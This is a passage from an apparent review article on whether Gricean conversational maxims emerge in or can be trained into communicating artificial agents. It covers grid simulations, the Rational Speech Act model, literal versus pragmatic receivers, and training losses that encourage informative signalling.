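| Quantity | How likely an agent is to signal when it detects an event | The most frequent signallers came to dominate over a few hundred generations |
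| Quality | How likely a signal is to name the right colour | The population converged on truthful signals within about 100 generations |
| Relation | How wide an area around itself an agent reports on | The population converged on the narrowest area within about 100 generations |

He first tested the maxims one at a time. In the Quality runs, every agent that detected an event signalled, and in the Relation runs, every agent also signalled truthfully. He then let all three habits vary at once. An agent with a more successful neighbour now copied just one of that neighbour's habits at random, which could easily be one that had nothing to do with the neighbour's success. The population still converged on the highest value of all three habits, but it took about 600 generations.

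Signalling can spread even when it helps only the sender's neighbours, because agents whose neighbours signal know the colour more often. Suppose that each agent has eight neighbours and that the same event covers all nine agents. An agent with silent neighbours knows the colour only when it can see for itself, on 10% of rounds. If all eight neighbours always signal, it knows the colour unless all nine agents are blind, so it knows on 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, of rounds.

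On a straight border between a region of signallers and a region of silent agents, a signaller has five neighbours that signal, so it knows the colour on 47% of rounds. A silent agent just across the border has three, and knows the colour on 34%. The silent agent therefore copies its more successful signalling neighbour, and the border moves. The gap between their success rates also leaves room for a small penalty on each signal, and Grim found that Quantity spread even when signals carried a penalty.

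When a lone signaller is surrounded by silent agents, its neighbours know the colour on 19% of rounds because they can hear the signaller, which still knows it on only 10%. The signaller therefore copies one of them and stops signalling. Signalling has to start in a cluster, which a random starting grid can supply.

The coding of Relation is open to question. An agent that reports on too wide an area may signal "red" when the red event is some distance away. Its neighbour then acts red needlessly, as it would after a false report. Reporting too widely and reporting falsely have different sources of error, but they harm the receiver in the same way, so it is not surprising that copying the most successful neighbour removes both.

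### Storm warnings

Grim measures Quantity by how often an agent reports, but an agent can report every time and still say too little. His second experiment comes closer to what Grice meant by giving enough information. The events are now storms of grades 1 to 4, and an agent prepares up to some grade, gaining a point for each grade it gets right and losing a point for each it gets wrong. Preparing for grade 2 in a grade 2 storm earns 2 points. Preparing for grade 3 in the same storm wastes effort and earns 1. Preparing only for grade 1 in a grade 4 storm gains 1 point and loses 3.

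Senders in this experiment always tell the truth, but they may understate. They can report a grade 4 storm as "2" because it is at least grade 2. Receivers may prepare for a higher grade than the one they hear. Each agent starts with random tendencies to understate when sending and to overreact when receiving.

Over a few hundred generations, senders came to name the full grade and receivers came to prepare for exactly the grade they heard, although the agents could have settled on a code in which senders understate and receivers compensate by preparing for more than they hear. The receivers changed sooner than the senders. Grim attributes the senders' slowness largely to the payoffs. A receiver that overreacts lowers its own score, whereas a sender that understates lowers its neighbours' scores and is affected only indirectly.

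The result resembles how people take "five apples" to mean five and no more. Grim is unsure whether it counts as implicature in the full sense, because these agents do not reason about what a sender could have said instead.

### Why it matters who copies whom

Grim considers local interaction the key to his results. His clearest demonstration uses a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When agents played and copied their neighbours, the grid filled with agents playing tit for tat, which cooperate at first and then repeat the other player's last move. When agents still played their neighbours but copied the best scorer anywhere on the grid, agents that always defected took over.

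He does not report the same comparison for the maxims, but the border example suggests why mixing could matter there too. If agents received signals from random members of the population, signallers and silent agents would receive equally useful information on average. Any disadvantage from signalling would then leave the signallers worse off than the silent agents.

Van Rooy's *Evolution of conventional meaning and conversational principles* describes a more general version of this condition. He calls interaction positively correlated when agents that use a strategy meet one another more often than their share of the population would predict. If they meet only one another, the only stable outcome is the strategy that does best against itself. A grid of agents that copy their neighbours creates this correlation without anyone arranging it.

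Earlier work by Asher, Sher and Williams, *Game Theoretic Foundations for Gricean Constraints*, assumed that agents interact across the whole population. Grim, citing correspondence with Asher, says they could obtain sincerity only with very strong assumptions about what a speaker gains immediately by telling the truth. Van Rooy describes their account of Quality as a somewhat unusual version of costly signalling, the theory that signals stay honest because a sender loses more than it gains by deceiving. Grim's senders need no such direct incentive, because they tend to live among agents with similar habits and benefit from those agents' signals.

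A shared reward removes the incentive to mislead, since a sender that misleads its partner also lowers its own reward. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) prove that, in their formal model, Gricean cooperation, including sincerity, is equivalent to an alignment of the participants' preferences. They state the principles of cooperation as defaults, so agents *normally* believe what they say.

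### What the researchers built in

*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) cites the card search as showing that the maxims "naturally emerge" in multi-agent systems, yet it gives its own agent explicit Gricean norms. Grim likewise concludes that behaviour in accord with Quality, Quantity and Relation arises on its own in certain kinds of network. Planners and simple imitators both ended up with truthful, relevant signals, which is good evidence that agents need neither a rule nor sophisticated reasoning to produce them. But both experiments gave the agents a good deal to start with.

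Most importantly, the agents in both studies started with a vocabulary. Vogel and colleagues took theirs from human players, and Grim's agents already understood the colour words. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* describes a version of the Dec-POMDP in which messages have no prior meaning. Agents in that position have to solve Lewis's coordination problem before they can lie, because lying requires an established code.

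In earlier work, Grim and his collaborators had shown that agents on a grid can develop meanings for sounds. Their agents could make two sounds in a world of drifting food and predators. The agents started with random neural networks, learned from successful neighbours, and came to use one sound for food and the other for danger. Two dialects spread across the grid, with the meanings of the two sounds swapped between them. Grim predicted that combining the two kinds of simulation would lead agents to develop meanings and maxim-like habits together, but he had not yet tried it.

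Both experiments also used trusting receivers. ListenerBot updates its beliefs on whatever it hears, and Grim's agents act on every colour word. In *The rejection game* (Incurvati and Sbardolini, 2023), the receiver can reject what it hears. The sender sees which of two states holds and asserts one of them, and the receiver accepts or rejects the assertion without seeing the state. The sender gains whenever the receiver accepts, and the receiver gains by accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods. Both learn by trial and error. An optional setting, called sympathy, gives the sender a share of the receiver's gain from accepting a truth.

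A sender choosing at random would pick the fully truthful strategy 25% of the time. Senders picked it about 22% of the time with rejection but no sympathy, and 27.6% of the time with sympathy but no rejection. With both, they picked it almost always in games with two or three states, and more than 90% of the time with four. With five or more states, senders could not find the truthful strategy fast enough, and receivers did better by rejecting everything.

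The 27.6% is the surprising figure, because a sympathetic sender earns more from a truth than from a lie. Incurvati and Sbardolini think that senders who face no threat of rejection settle too early, since every assertion earns something and so reinforces whatever they tried first. A planner like DialogBot compares the expected results of its options, so it can act on a modest difference in reward. An agent that learns by trial and error may need its bad signals to earn nothing.

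Finally, agents in both experiments that could observe their surroundings saw them correctly, so neither experiment tested how sure a sender should be before it speaks. Chatain's *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game* shows that a sender's uncertainty can lead it to break the maxims even when sender and receiver have identical payoffs. In one of the paper's games, the sender has some degree of belief that all the cookies have been eaten, and can say "some" or "all". The receiver guesses that degree of belief, and both players score more the closer the guess is. A sender that follows Quality strictly says "all" only when it is certain.

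Suppose that a quarter of senders are certain that all the cookies are gone, a quarter are certain that some are left, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Both players lose the square of the receiver's error. If senders say "all" only when they are certain, the receiver should guess 1 on hearing "all" and one third on hearing "some", because one third is the average belief of the senders who say "some". But then any sender that is more than two-thirds sure does better by saying "all", since its belief is closer to 1 than to one third. The strict rule is therefore unstable, even though no sender wants to deceive the receiver.

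A harsher payoff can make senders follow Quality in this game. If the players suffer an infinite loss whenever the receiver rules out something the sender considers possible, a sender will say "all" only if it is certain that "all" is true. But Chatain finds that with this payoff, Quantity can fail in another game. Suppose a sender knows that there is coffee in the cupboard and thinks there is an even chance that there is also tea. "Coffee" is the most informative thing it knows to be true. But if most senders who say "coffee" know that there is no tea, the receiver will conclude that tea is very unlikely. The vaguer "coffee or tea" can give the receiver a more accurate idea of what the sender believes, and so give both players a higher payoff.

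One response is to relax Quality so that a sender may assert anything whose probability it puts above some threshold. Chatain leaves open whether this would restore the maxims, and points to an objection from philosophy. It seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" only because the lottery had 100 tickets, even though the statement is 99% likely to be true. Designers of artificial agents can ignore that intuition and set the threshold by how bad a mistake would be, as in the parcel task, provided that the receiver knows the threshold.

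## Can an artificial receiver infer more than a signal says?

An artificial receiver can infer more than a signal's literal meaning if it has a model of how the sender chooses signals. ListenerBot and Grim's agents had no such model and interpreted every message literally. Grice's stranded driver worked out that the garage was probably open by asking why a cooperative passer-by would mention it. A program can make a similar inference by comparing the signal it received with others a cooperative sender could have sent.

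### The Rational Speech Act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this comparison into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Act model. Suppose that the sender wants the receiver to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The sender may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and each object is equally likely to be the target. The calculation has three steps, in which ∝ means "in proportion to":

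1. The literal listener is an imaginary receiver that assumes only that the word is true. Its probability for object o after word w is L₀(o | w) ∝ P(o) if the word fits the object, and 0 if it does not.
2. The speaker chooses words by how well they would inform the literal listener, minus a cost C(w) for sending them: S(w | o) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(o | w) − C(w))). The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best word.
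3. The pragmatic listener, which is the actual receiver, works back from the word to the object with Bayes' rule: L₁(o | w) ∝ S(w | o) × P(o).

If the model doesn't penalize any word and α is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm. The speaker then chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener assigns to the target after hearing it.

| Target | Words that fit, with the literal listener's probability for the target | Chance that the speaker says "blue" | Pragmatic listener's probability after "blue" |
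|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | "blue" 1/2, "circle" 1 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | "green" 1, "square" 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from scaling 1/2 and 1/3 so that they add up to 1. The literal listener is undecided between the two blue objects, but the pragmatic listener favours the square because a sender who meant the circle had a better word available. The online tutorial *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* gives the same example in code. Raising α strengthens the inference, with the blue square's probability rising to 0.89 at α = 4.

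Frank and Goodman compared the model with bets that 745 people made in games like this one. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with bets on which word a speaker would use, and at 0.99 with bets on which object a speaker meant. The correlation for objects fell to 0.87 without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100. It also depended on a separate measurement of how noticeable each object was, so it does not show on its own how much people reasoned about the speaker.

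### Which maxims the model contains

In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank present the model as replacing Grice's maxims with a single version of the cooperative principle, stated in terms of utility. The term log L₀ rewards the speaker for being informative, as the first Quantity maxim requires. The cost term rewards brevity, which falls under Manner, and also discourages surplus information if every extra word has a cost.

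The receiver needs to know the sender's costs to draw the right conclusion. If "circle" has a cost of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the sender says "blue" half the time whether it means the blue circle or the blue square. Hearing "blue" then gives the receiver no reason to favour either object, so the implicature disappears.

The basic model has no term for Relation, because it gives the speaker equal credit for information about any aspect of the world. Goodman and Frank describe an extension that gives the speaker credit only for information about the current topic. In the parcel task, a speaker whose topic was the room would get no credit for naming the colour.

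The model assumes that the speaker follows Quality. The literal listener gives zero probability to any object that a word does not fit. The speaker's utility is based on the logarithm of that probability, so a false word has a utility of minus infinity and the speaker never uses it. A receiver that uses this model is therefore as trusting as ListenerBot, although it infers more from each message. Another extension handles a sender who is unsure of the facts by averaging the utility over everything the sender considers possible. If a word is false in even one of those possibilities, the sender will not use it, just as the infinite loss ruled out such statements in Chatain's cookie game.

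### Implicature as a by-product of planning

In the card search, DialogBot expected its partner to interpret messages literally. In *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013) also gave the receiver a model of the sender. They programmed no implicatures and rewarded the receiver only for completing the task.

In one reference game, a sender had to identify one of three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. The sender could say only "moustache", "glasses" or "hat". A literal receiver would pick the right face two thirds of the time, since only "hat" fits a single face. The planning receiver worked out that a sender who meant the face with the hat would have said "hat", so "glasses" had to mean the face with glasses and a moustache. That left "moustache" for the face with only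 a moustache, so each word identified one face.

They then returned to the board of 231 squares, with nine phrases for places. They estimated the literal meaning of "top" by pooling every phrase containing the word, including "top left", from records of people playing the game. The receiver assumed that the sender would name its square with the phrase that fitted best. On hearing "top", it could then exclude the top left corner, because a sender naming that corner would have said "top left". The table gives the receiver's remaining uncertainty in bits, alongside the spread of squares that people meant when they used exactly that phrase.

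| Phrase | Literal interpretation | With a model of the sender | What people meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "middle" | 7.16 | 2.35 | 6.14 |
| "top" | 6.68 | 3.46 | 5.74 |
| "top left" | 5.75 | 5.17 | 5.82 |

The general phrases became much more precise, as they should if "top" implicates "not top left". But the receiver narrowed them much more than human usage supports. For "middle", 2.35 bits is equivalent to about 5 equally likely squares, and 6.14 bits to about 70. This confidence would be justified if the receiver's partner were a program that always chose the best-fitting phrase, but with a human partner, the receiver would often search too small an area. The researchers did not report whether the narrower interpretations helped pairs find the card.

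### Adding the reasoning to a learned code

Agents that invent their own code have no dictionary of literal meanings, but their learned habits can serve as one. Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, trained a sender and a receiver on a million rounds of a game in which the receiver had to pick the target from two objects. Their code mostly described colour, so it failed when the two objects had the same or similar colours. The researchers then kept the agents' learned habits fixed and added reasoning about the partner.

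They tried three methods in which both agents reason. The first was the Rational Speech Act model with α = 1. The second, iterated best response, picks the single best option at each step instead of spreading probability over several. In the third, GameTable-sequential, both agents list the complete codes that would work for the objects in front of them and use shared rules to settle on what a message means. The last column below gives results when each agent had only a learned imitation of its partner, about 97% similar to the real one.

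| Method | All pairs | Similar colours | Similar colours, imperfect partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code alone | 90.1% | 53.0% | – |
| Rational Speech Act | 90.7% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| Iterated best response | 95.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| GameTable-sequential | 98.8% | 94.0% | 69.9% |

The Rational Speech Act model barely improved on guessing for the difficult pairs. Similar objects start with similar probabilities, and a low α keeps them similar, whereas iterated best response acts on even a small difference. Reasoning by the sender alone also helped little, reaching at most 55.6% on these pairs, because the receiver did not respond enough to the sender's unusual messages. When both agents reasoned, they found uses for underused messages already in the code. For example, without reasoning, the sender described almost all white and yellow targets as "okccc", but with GameTable-sequential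 it described some of the white ones as "okdcc".

The 94% is weaker evidence for Grice than it looks. Kang and colleagues say that GameTable-sequential is less about Gricean conversation than about reaching a consensus, since the agents depart somewhat from their habits to agree. The agreement is also fragile, as the drop to 69.9% shows.

### Conversations with several turns

Each game so far is decided by a single message. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to conversations in which each agent knows something the other does not. In its test game, two agents face the same row of cards, each marked with a letter (A or B) and a number (1 or 2). One agent sees only the letters and the other only the numbers. They take turns naming a position and try to find the card marked A1, if there is one.

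The extended model scores a message by how much it helps the partner identify the A1 card, rather than by how well it describes the sender's own cards. Each agent also estimates what its partner can see. For each row the partner might be looking at, the agent multiplies the probabilities that a partner seeing that row would have sent each of the messages received so far. Suppose a partner who sees an A only on card 1 always names card 1, while a partner who sees an A on cards 1 and 2 names each half the time. If the two rows were equally likely at the start, hearing "card 1" twice makes the first row four times as likely as the second.

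Over 500 rounds, agents using the full model found the right answer more often than literal agents and agents that reasoned only about the latest message. Estienne and colleagues also tried a rule against returning to positions the agents had abandoned. The rule made no difference to the full model, which suggests it was already getting this information from the conversation. They set α to 2.5. At 1 or below, every version that reasoned repeatedly ended up treating all options as equally likely.

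In one game with six cards, the agents named positions 1, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 5, and the A1 card was at position 5. The stray "2" arose because the agents chose messages at random, in proportion to their scores. A receiver that expects occasional noise can recover from such a message, as this one did.

The second test used 65 scripted conversations between a doctor and a patient, with a small language model supplying the literal speaker's probabilities. Lower scores are better, and mean that a method assigned higher probability to the actual conversation and the correct disease.

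| Method | Surprise at the messages | Surprise at the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 18.00 | 3.29 |
| Rational Speech Act | 14.27 | 2.86 |
| Collaborative Rational Speech Act | 8.18 | 2.19 |

If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct disease rose from about 4% to about 11%, a clear improvement but far from a reliable diagnosis. The conversations followed templates, and the method needs a fixed list of possible messages at every turn.

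### The cost of considering the alternatives

The reasoning depends on what the sender could have said instead, and working that out can take a lot of computation. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) identify scoring every possible message as the step that takes the most computation, and say it is impossible when the language allows infinitely many sentences. Private information multiplies the number of combinations to consider. With six cards, the collaborative model has to consider 64 rows of letters, 64 rows of numbers, 7 answers and 6 messages, or 172,032 combinations for each round of reasoning. With ten cards, there are more than 115 million.

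Designers can reduce the computation by having agents consider fewer messages. Kang and colleagues kept only the most likely messages for each object, up to a combined probability of 75%. Agents can also do the work during training. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* explores senders that learn to communicate successfully with an internal model of a receiver, instead of repeating the full calculation for every message. A receiver can also ask for clarification. In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that this took less computation than pragmatic reasoning but made interactions longer. Asking suits agents that can easily exchange extra messages, but is little use to a receiver that has to act at once.

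Agents also have to stop reasoning about each other at some depth, but the early rounds often provide most of the benefit. In the example with the blue objects, another round of reasoning by each side raises the blue square's probability only from 0.60 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues found that two rounds did about as well as continuing until the answers stopped changing. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (2020) reports that agents can learn a pragmatic code while modelling only one level of belief about another's beliefs. People may not go much deeper. Goodman and Frank report that participants in several experiments did no better than chance when a game required deeper reasoning, although about 15% managed it in a later study.

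### When the receiver is wrong about the sender

A more serious problem arises when the receiver reads a hidden meaning into a word the sender chose carelessly. In a version of the three-object example, the receiver gains 1 for choosing the right object, loses 2 for choosing a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining to choose. A literal sender picks at random between the two words that fit the target. An informative sender always picks the word that best identifies it.

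The literal receiver assumes a literal sender, so on hearing "blue" it sees even odds and declines. The pragmatic receiver assumes an informative sender and is certain that "blue" means the blue square. Their average scores are:

| | Literal receiver | Pragmatic receiver |
|---|---|---|
| **Informative sender** | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **Literal sender** | 0.33 | 0.00 |

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that this ranking holds, apart from ties, in every game where sender and receiver share a payoff. The pragmatic receiver is by definition the best partner for the informative sender, so 1.00 must be at least 0.67. The informative sender chooses its words to suit a literal receiver, so 0.67 must be at least 0.33. The literal receiver is the best partner for the literal sender, so 0.33 must be at least 0.00. A receiver that doesn't know its sender therefore risks less by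 interpreting messages literally.

Milli and Dragan also tested this by having a simulated robot use demonstrations from 60 people to infer which coloured tiles were safe to cross. The literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. People varied in how they taught, and the pragmatic robot was more sensitive to that variation.

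Even a receiver with the right model of its sender may gain more from fuller messages than from reasoning about the sender. Naszádi and colleagues had receivers pick one of five pictures from a message naming its colour, its shape or both. A sender that expected a literal receiver used 1.24 words on average, while one that expected a pragmatic receiver used 1.09. With the briefer sender, pragmatic reasoning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2%. With the fuller sender, literal receivers scored 85.5% and pragmatic receivers 85.6%. The receivers had learned the words imperfectly, so a second word helped them more than pragmatic reasoning about the first. Real partners may also disagree about which words apply. VanderHoeven and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act model to analyse a human block-building conversation in which participants assigned the same block to different colour categories.

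Language models tend to interpret messages pragmatically by default, though a designer can prompt them to do otherwise. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models used context to fill in details missing from instructions, without being given examples or guidance. Even when the speaker was literal and feedback suggested that this inference was probably wrong, Claude made it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

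A receiver could instead infer the sender's type along with the signal's meaning, as in a version of the model that Goodman and Frank describe. If the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be literal or informative, "blue" means the blue square with probability two thirds. With the payoffs above, choosing the blue square then earns 0 on average, so the receiver should act on the implicature only if it thinks the sender is more likely to be informative than literal. This may not be enough with people, since Milli and Dragan found that estimating how much each person was trying to teach did not improve the robot's inferences.

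Agents that meet repeatedly have more evidence about each other. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that each had to choose a different option without communicating. When the agents could recall only the previous round, pairs whose depths of reasoning differed by exactly one step scored the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs scored 0. The researchers then built an agent that predicts its partner's move at three depths and relies on the depth that has predicted best so far. A receiver could use the same method to choose between literal and pragmatic interpretation, provided it learns after each message what the sender meant.

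## Can training make signals informative?

Agents that start without a shared code can learn one by trial and error, but they often end up not using the channel. To prevent this, Eccles and colleagues added their two Gricean training objectives, one for the sender and one for the receiver. In their digit-summing task, all 50 training runs produced useful communication with both objectives added, compared with none of 50 when the agents learned from the task reward alone.

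### Why agents leave a channel unused

In the stalemate from the signalling game, the sender signals at random and the receiver ignores it. This looks easy to break, because learners vary their behaviour and even slight consistency in the sender's signals would seem to give the receiver something to learn from.

Eccles and colleagues point out that this fails in some tasks where one act is clearly best without any message. Suppose a parcel is upstairs 60% of the time, and the receiver scores 1 for searching the right floor. By always going upstairs, it scores 0.60 on average. The sender begins to favour signal A for upstairs and B for downstairs, choosing the matching signal 55% of the time. When the receiver hears B, the chance that the parcel is downstairs is still only 45%, so it should go upstairs anyway. Following the signals improves the receiver's score only once the sender matches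 them to the floor more than 60% of the time, and until then the sender gets no reward for improving.

A common training method makes this worse by giving learners a small bonus for behaving randomly, so that they keep trying new things. On a message channel, the bonus pushes the sender back towards random messages.

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a training run that ends with a useless channel has reached the wrong equilibrium, a stable outcome that neither agent can improve on alone. A better optimiser would not help, but a small penalty for each message might steer the agents to a different equilibrium. Such a penalty can also teach agents never to speak, so the training in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) combines a penalty for speaking with a separate one for staying silent.

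Some senders learn to send informative messages without help. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that learns from reward and a receiver that always knows the sender's current habits. The state is a point between 0 and 1, the receiver estimates it, and both lose the square of the error. If the sender uses one message slightly more often near 0.9, the receiver's estimate on hearing it moves slightly towards 0.9. This slightly reduces the sender's loss from using the message there, so the sender uses it more. In all 1,000 simulated runs that began with meaningless messages, the agents gained at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

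This receiver can respond to a weak signal with a small adjustment, whereas a receiver that has to choose a floor needs a signal strong enough to change its choice. This receiver also adapts to the sender instantly, but in most experiments the receiver has to learn at the same time as the sender.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

A receiver may not use the information that messages carry. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore separated two conditions in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it has observed or what it does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with a blank message.

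Researchers trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chooses from two, four or eight acts and a payoff table gives the result for each combination. The payoffs changed every round. Both agents saw the tables and exchanged messages before acting. The researchers measured the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next act. A score near zero means the message reveals almost nothing about the act.

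| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Partner receives random symbols instead of the messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and acts | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the normal runs, the agents appeared to announce their plans because of a side effect of the network's design. Their messages were about as informative when the partner never received them, so a benefit from communicating cannot explain why they were informative. To choose an act, a network has to sort situations by the act that suits them, and a message output that shares the same layers reflects this sorting even if the output itself is never trained.

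The receivers mostly ignored the messages. Changing a message had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of games with two acts and 99.9% of games with eight. The receiver could predict its partner's act about as well from the payoff tables as from the messages.

Lowe and colleagues recommend testing whether a receiver listens by changing a message and observing whether the receiver acts differently in the same situation. Correlations between messages and actions across many rounds can miss this influence. For example, a sender may always announce its act truthfully and the receiver may always pick the best reply. If the payoffs change from round to round, the best reply to the same announcement is sometimes act 1 and sometimes act 2, so on average the message seems to have no effect.

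They also advise measuring the benefit of a channel by training agents from scratch with and without it, since agents that lose the channel after training can fail simply because blank input is unfamiliar.

### Training the sender to vary its messages

Eccles and colleagues turned the two conditions into losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. The sender's loss started from the mutual information between its message M and its history X, which is everything it has observed, done and received so far:

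I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X)

The first term is high when the sender uses all its symbols about equally often overall, and the second is low when its choice of symbol is predictable from its history. Maximising the difference should lead the sender to use different symbols in different situations, but it produced poor codes.

The researchers suspected two mathematical causes. First, the highest-scoring senders choose their symbols with certainty, and at that point the slope of the second term is infinite, which causes problems for a method that learns by following slopes. Second, it is hard to move gradually from one of the best codes to another. If a sender always uses A in some situation but B would work better, it has to pass through a stage where it picks each half the time. The objective penalises this randomness, so the sender tends to stay with A.

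They replaced the second term with a target for how random the sender's choice should be:

L = −λ × H(M) + average of (H(M | X) − H_target)²

Here λ sets how much the overall variety of messages matters. The target was typically about half the maximum possible randomness, and its exact value made little difference. The sender can now shift from one symbol to another without a penalty at every intermediate stage. Some randomness is also harmless. With 20 symbols for ten digits, a sender can pick at random between two symbols reserved for each digit and still identify the digit perfectly.

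### Training the receiver to react

The receiver's loss compares how it acts with and without messages:

1. The receiver's network processes an episode with the real messages and gives a probability for each act.
2. The network processes the same episode again with zeros in place of the messages. Separate training makes this second result approximate the receiver's average behaviour when the messages are unknown.
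3. The loss falls as the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities grows.

For example, a receiver that goes to each floor half the time without messages, but goes upstairs 90% of the time after hearing A, has a difference of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A receiver that ignores messages has a difference of 0. The difference would still be 0.8 if A usually meant that the parcel was downstairs, because the loss rewards any reaction, whether or not it is correct.

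The comparison removes every earlier message because the receiver may need to act on information it got many steps ago. Removing only the latest message produced no improvement over training without the loss.

Each agent's loss makes learning easier for the other agent. Once a receiver reacts differently to different symbols, even arbitrarily, some symbols lead to better results than others, and the sender can learn which. To check this, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain by using the channel as well as possible, given its partner's current behavior. With the receiver's loss, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed. With the sender's loss, the order reversed. Without either loss, both gains stayed low.

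### What the two losses achieved

In the digit task, the receiver knows one digit and has to name the sum of two digits, so without communication it can be right only 10% of the time. The researchers counted a run as successful if it ended with more than 20% of answers correct.

Their second task, Treasure Hunt, takes place in a maze with four vertical tunnels and treasure at the bottom of one. One agent, the finder, can see the treasure from below but can't reach it. The other, the collector, can reach it but has to go down a tunnel to see whether it is there. At every step, each agent can send one of five symbols. Both get a reward of 1 when the collector reaches the treasure, which then reappears at the bottom of a randomly chosen tunnel. A run counted as successful if its final reward was above 13, the highest reached in 50 runs without a communication channel.

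| Added losses | Digit task: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Receiver's only | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Sender's only | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the difference between 98% and 100% amounts to one run. The gains over training without the losses are far too large to be due to chance.

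In Treasure Hunt, the losses helped mainly by making agents more likely to find a code, and less by improving the codes they found. Successful runs had an average reward of 14.67 without the losses and 15.41 with both. If the losses had only raised the share of successful runs from 28% to 94%, the mean reward would have risen to about 14.5, and that rise is roughly three quarters of the total gain.

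Many of the codes remained poor. In the run with the median reward among those trained with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. When the treasure was elsewhere, the collector had to search the other three tunnels. This finder breaches Grice's first maxim of Quantity, because the collector needs to know which tunnel to enter and the finder could have learned to report more.

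The collector did use the messages it received. The researchers replaced every message with the same symbol, one that usually indicated a particular tunnel. In the median run, the collector then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. Lowe and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention.

### Rewarding the sender for influence

An earlier method put the incentive for listening on the sender. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for sending messages that changed what others did. For each receiver, with observation s and possible acts a, the reward for message m is:

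Σ P(a | m, s) × log [P(a | m, s) / P(a | s)]

P(a | s) is the receiver's average behaviour over all the messages the sender might have sent. The reward is zero if the message doesn't change the receiver's behaviour, and grows as that behaviour moves further from the average.

They tested this in two games where agents collect apples for themselves but do better as a group if they cooperate. Agents trained with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of training. In one game, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with no task reward. Across 100 training conditions for both games, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

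Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful to the receiver to influence it. The receiver can ignore any message, and because its actions are trained only on task reward, it should respond only to messages that help it.

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward in their own tasks and found no benefit. With the reward, none of the 50 runs in the digit task succeeded, and there was no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. They explain that, for a given receiver, the most influential way to send messages need not depend on what the sender has seen. Suppose a receiver goes upstairs on A and downstairs on B. If a parcel is equally likely to be on either floor, a sender that chooses A or B by coin toss has as much influence as one that reports where the parcel is. Jaques and colleagues' argument implies that a receiver that kept learning would eventually stop obeying the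 coin tosses. But that would remove the sender's influence without teaching it to report the parcel's location.

### How much of Grice the losses capture

The sender's loss captures part of the first Quantity maxim because it discourages messages that reveal nothing, but it doesn't account for what the receiver needs to know. In the parcel task, a sender limited to one bit would score equally well whether it reported the floor or the useless colour.

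Relation therefore depends on the task reward, and the finder that reported on only one tunnel shows that this reward may not be enough. The sender's loss can also work against the second Quantity maxim, since it encourages a sender to use all its symbols even when the receiver needs only a few distinctions.

The receiver's loss is further from Grice's account, in which the hearer works out what a cooperative speaker must mean. The loss only requires the receiver to act differently when it gets a message. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually unhelpful, particularly before the sender has a good code.

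*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) provides a mathematical reason to reward relevance directly. Chauhan and Bera prove that when a channel is too narrow to carry everything useful, what the sender has seen affects the best message only through how it changes the comparison between the receiver's options. In one set of small test problems, a code designed to reconstruct the sender's observation as accurately as possible lost 47% of the benefit of communicating. The proof is more general than this figure, which is specific to those problems.

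### What researchers use now

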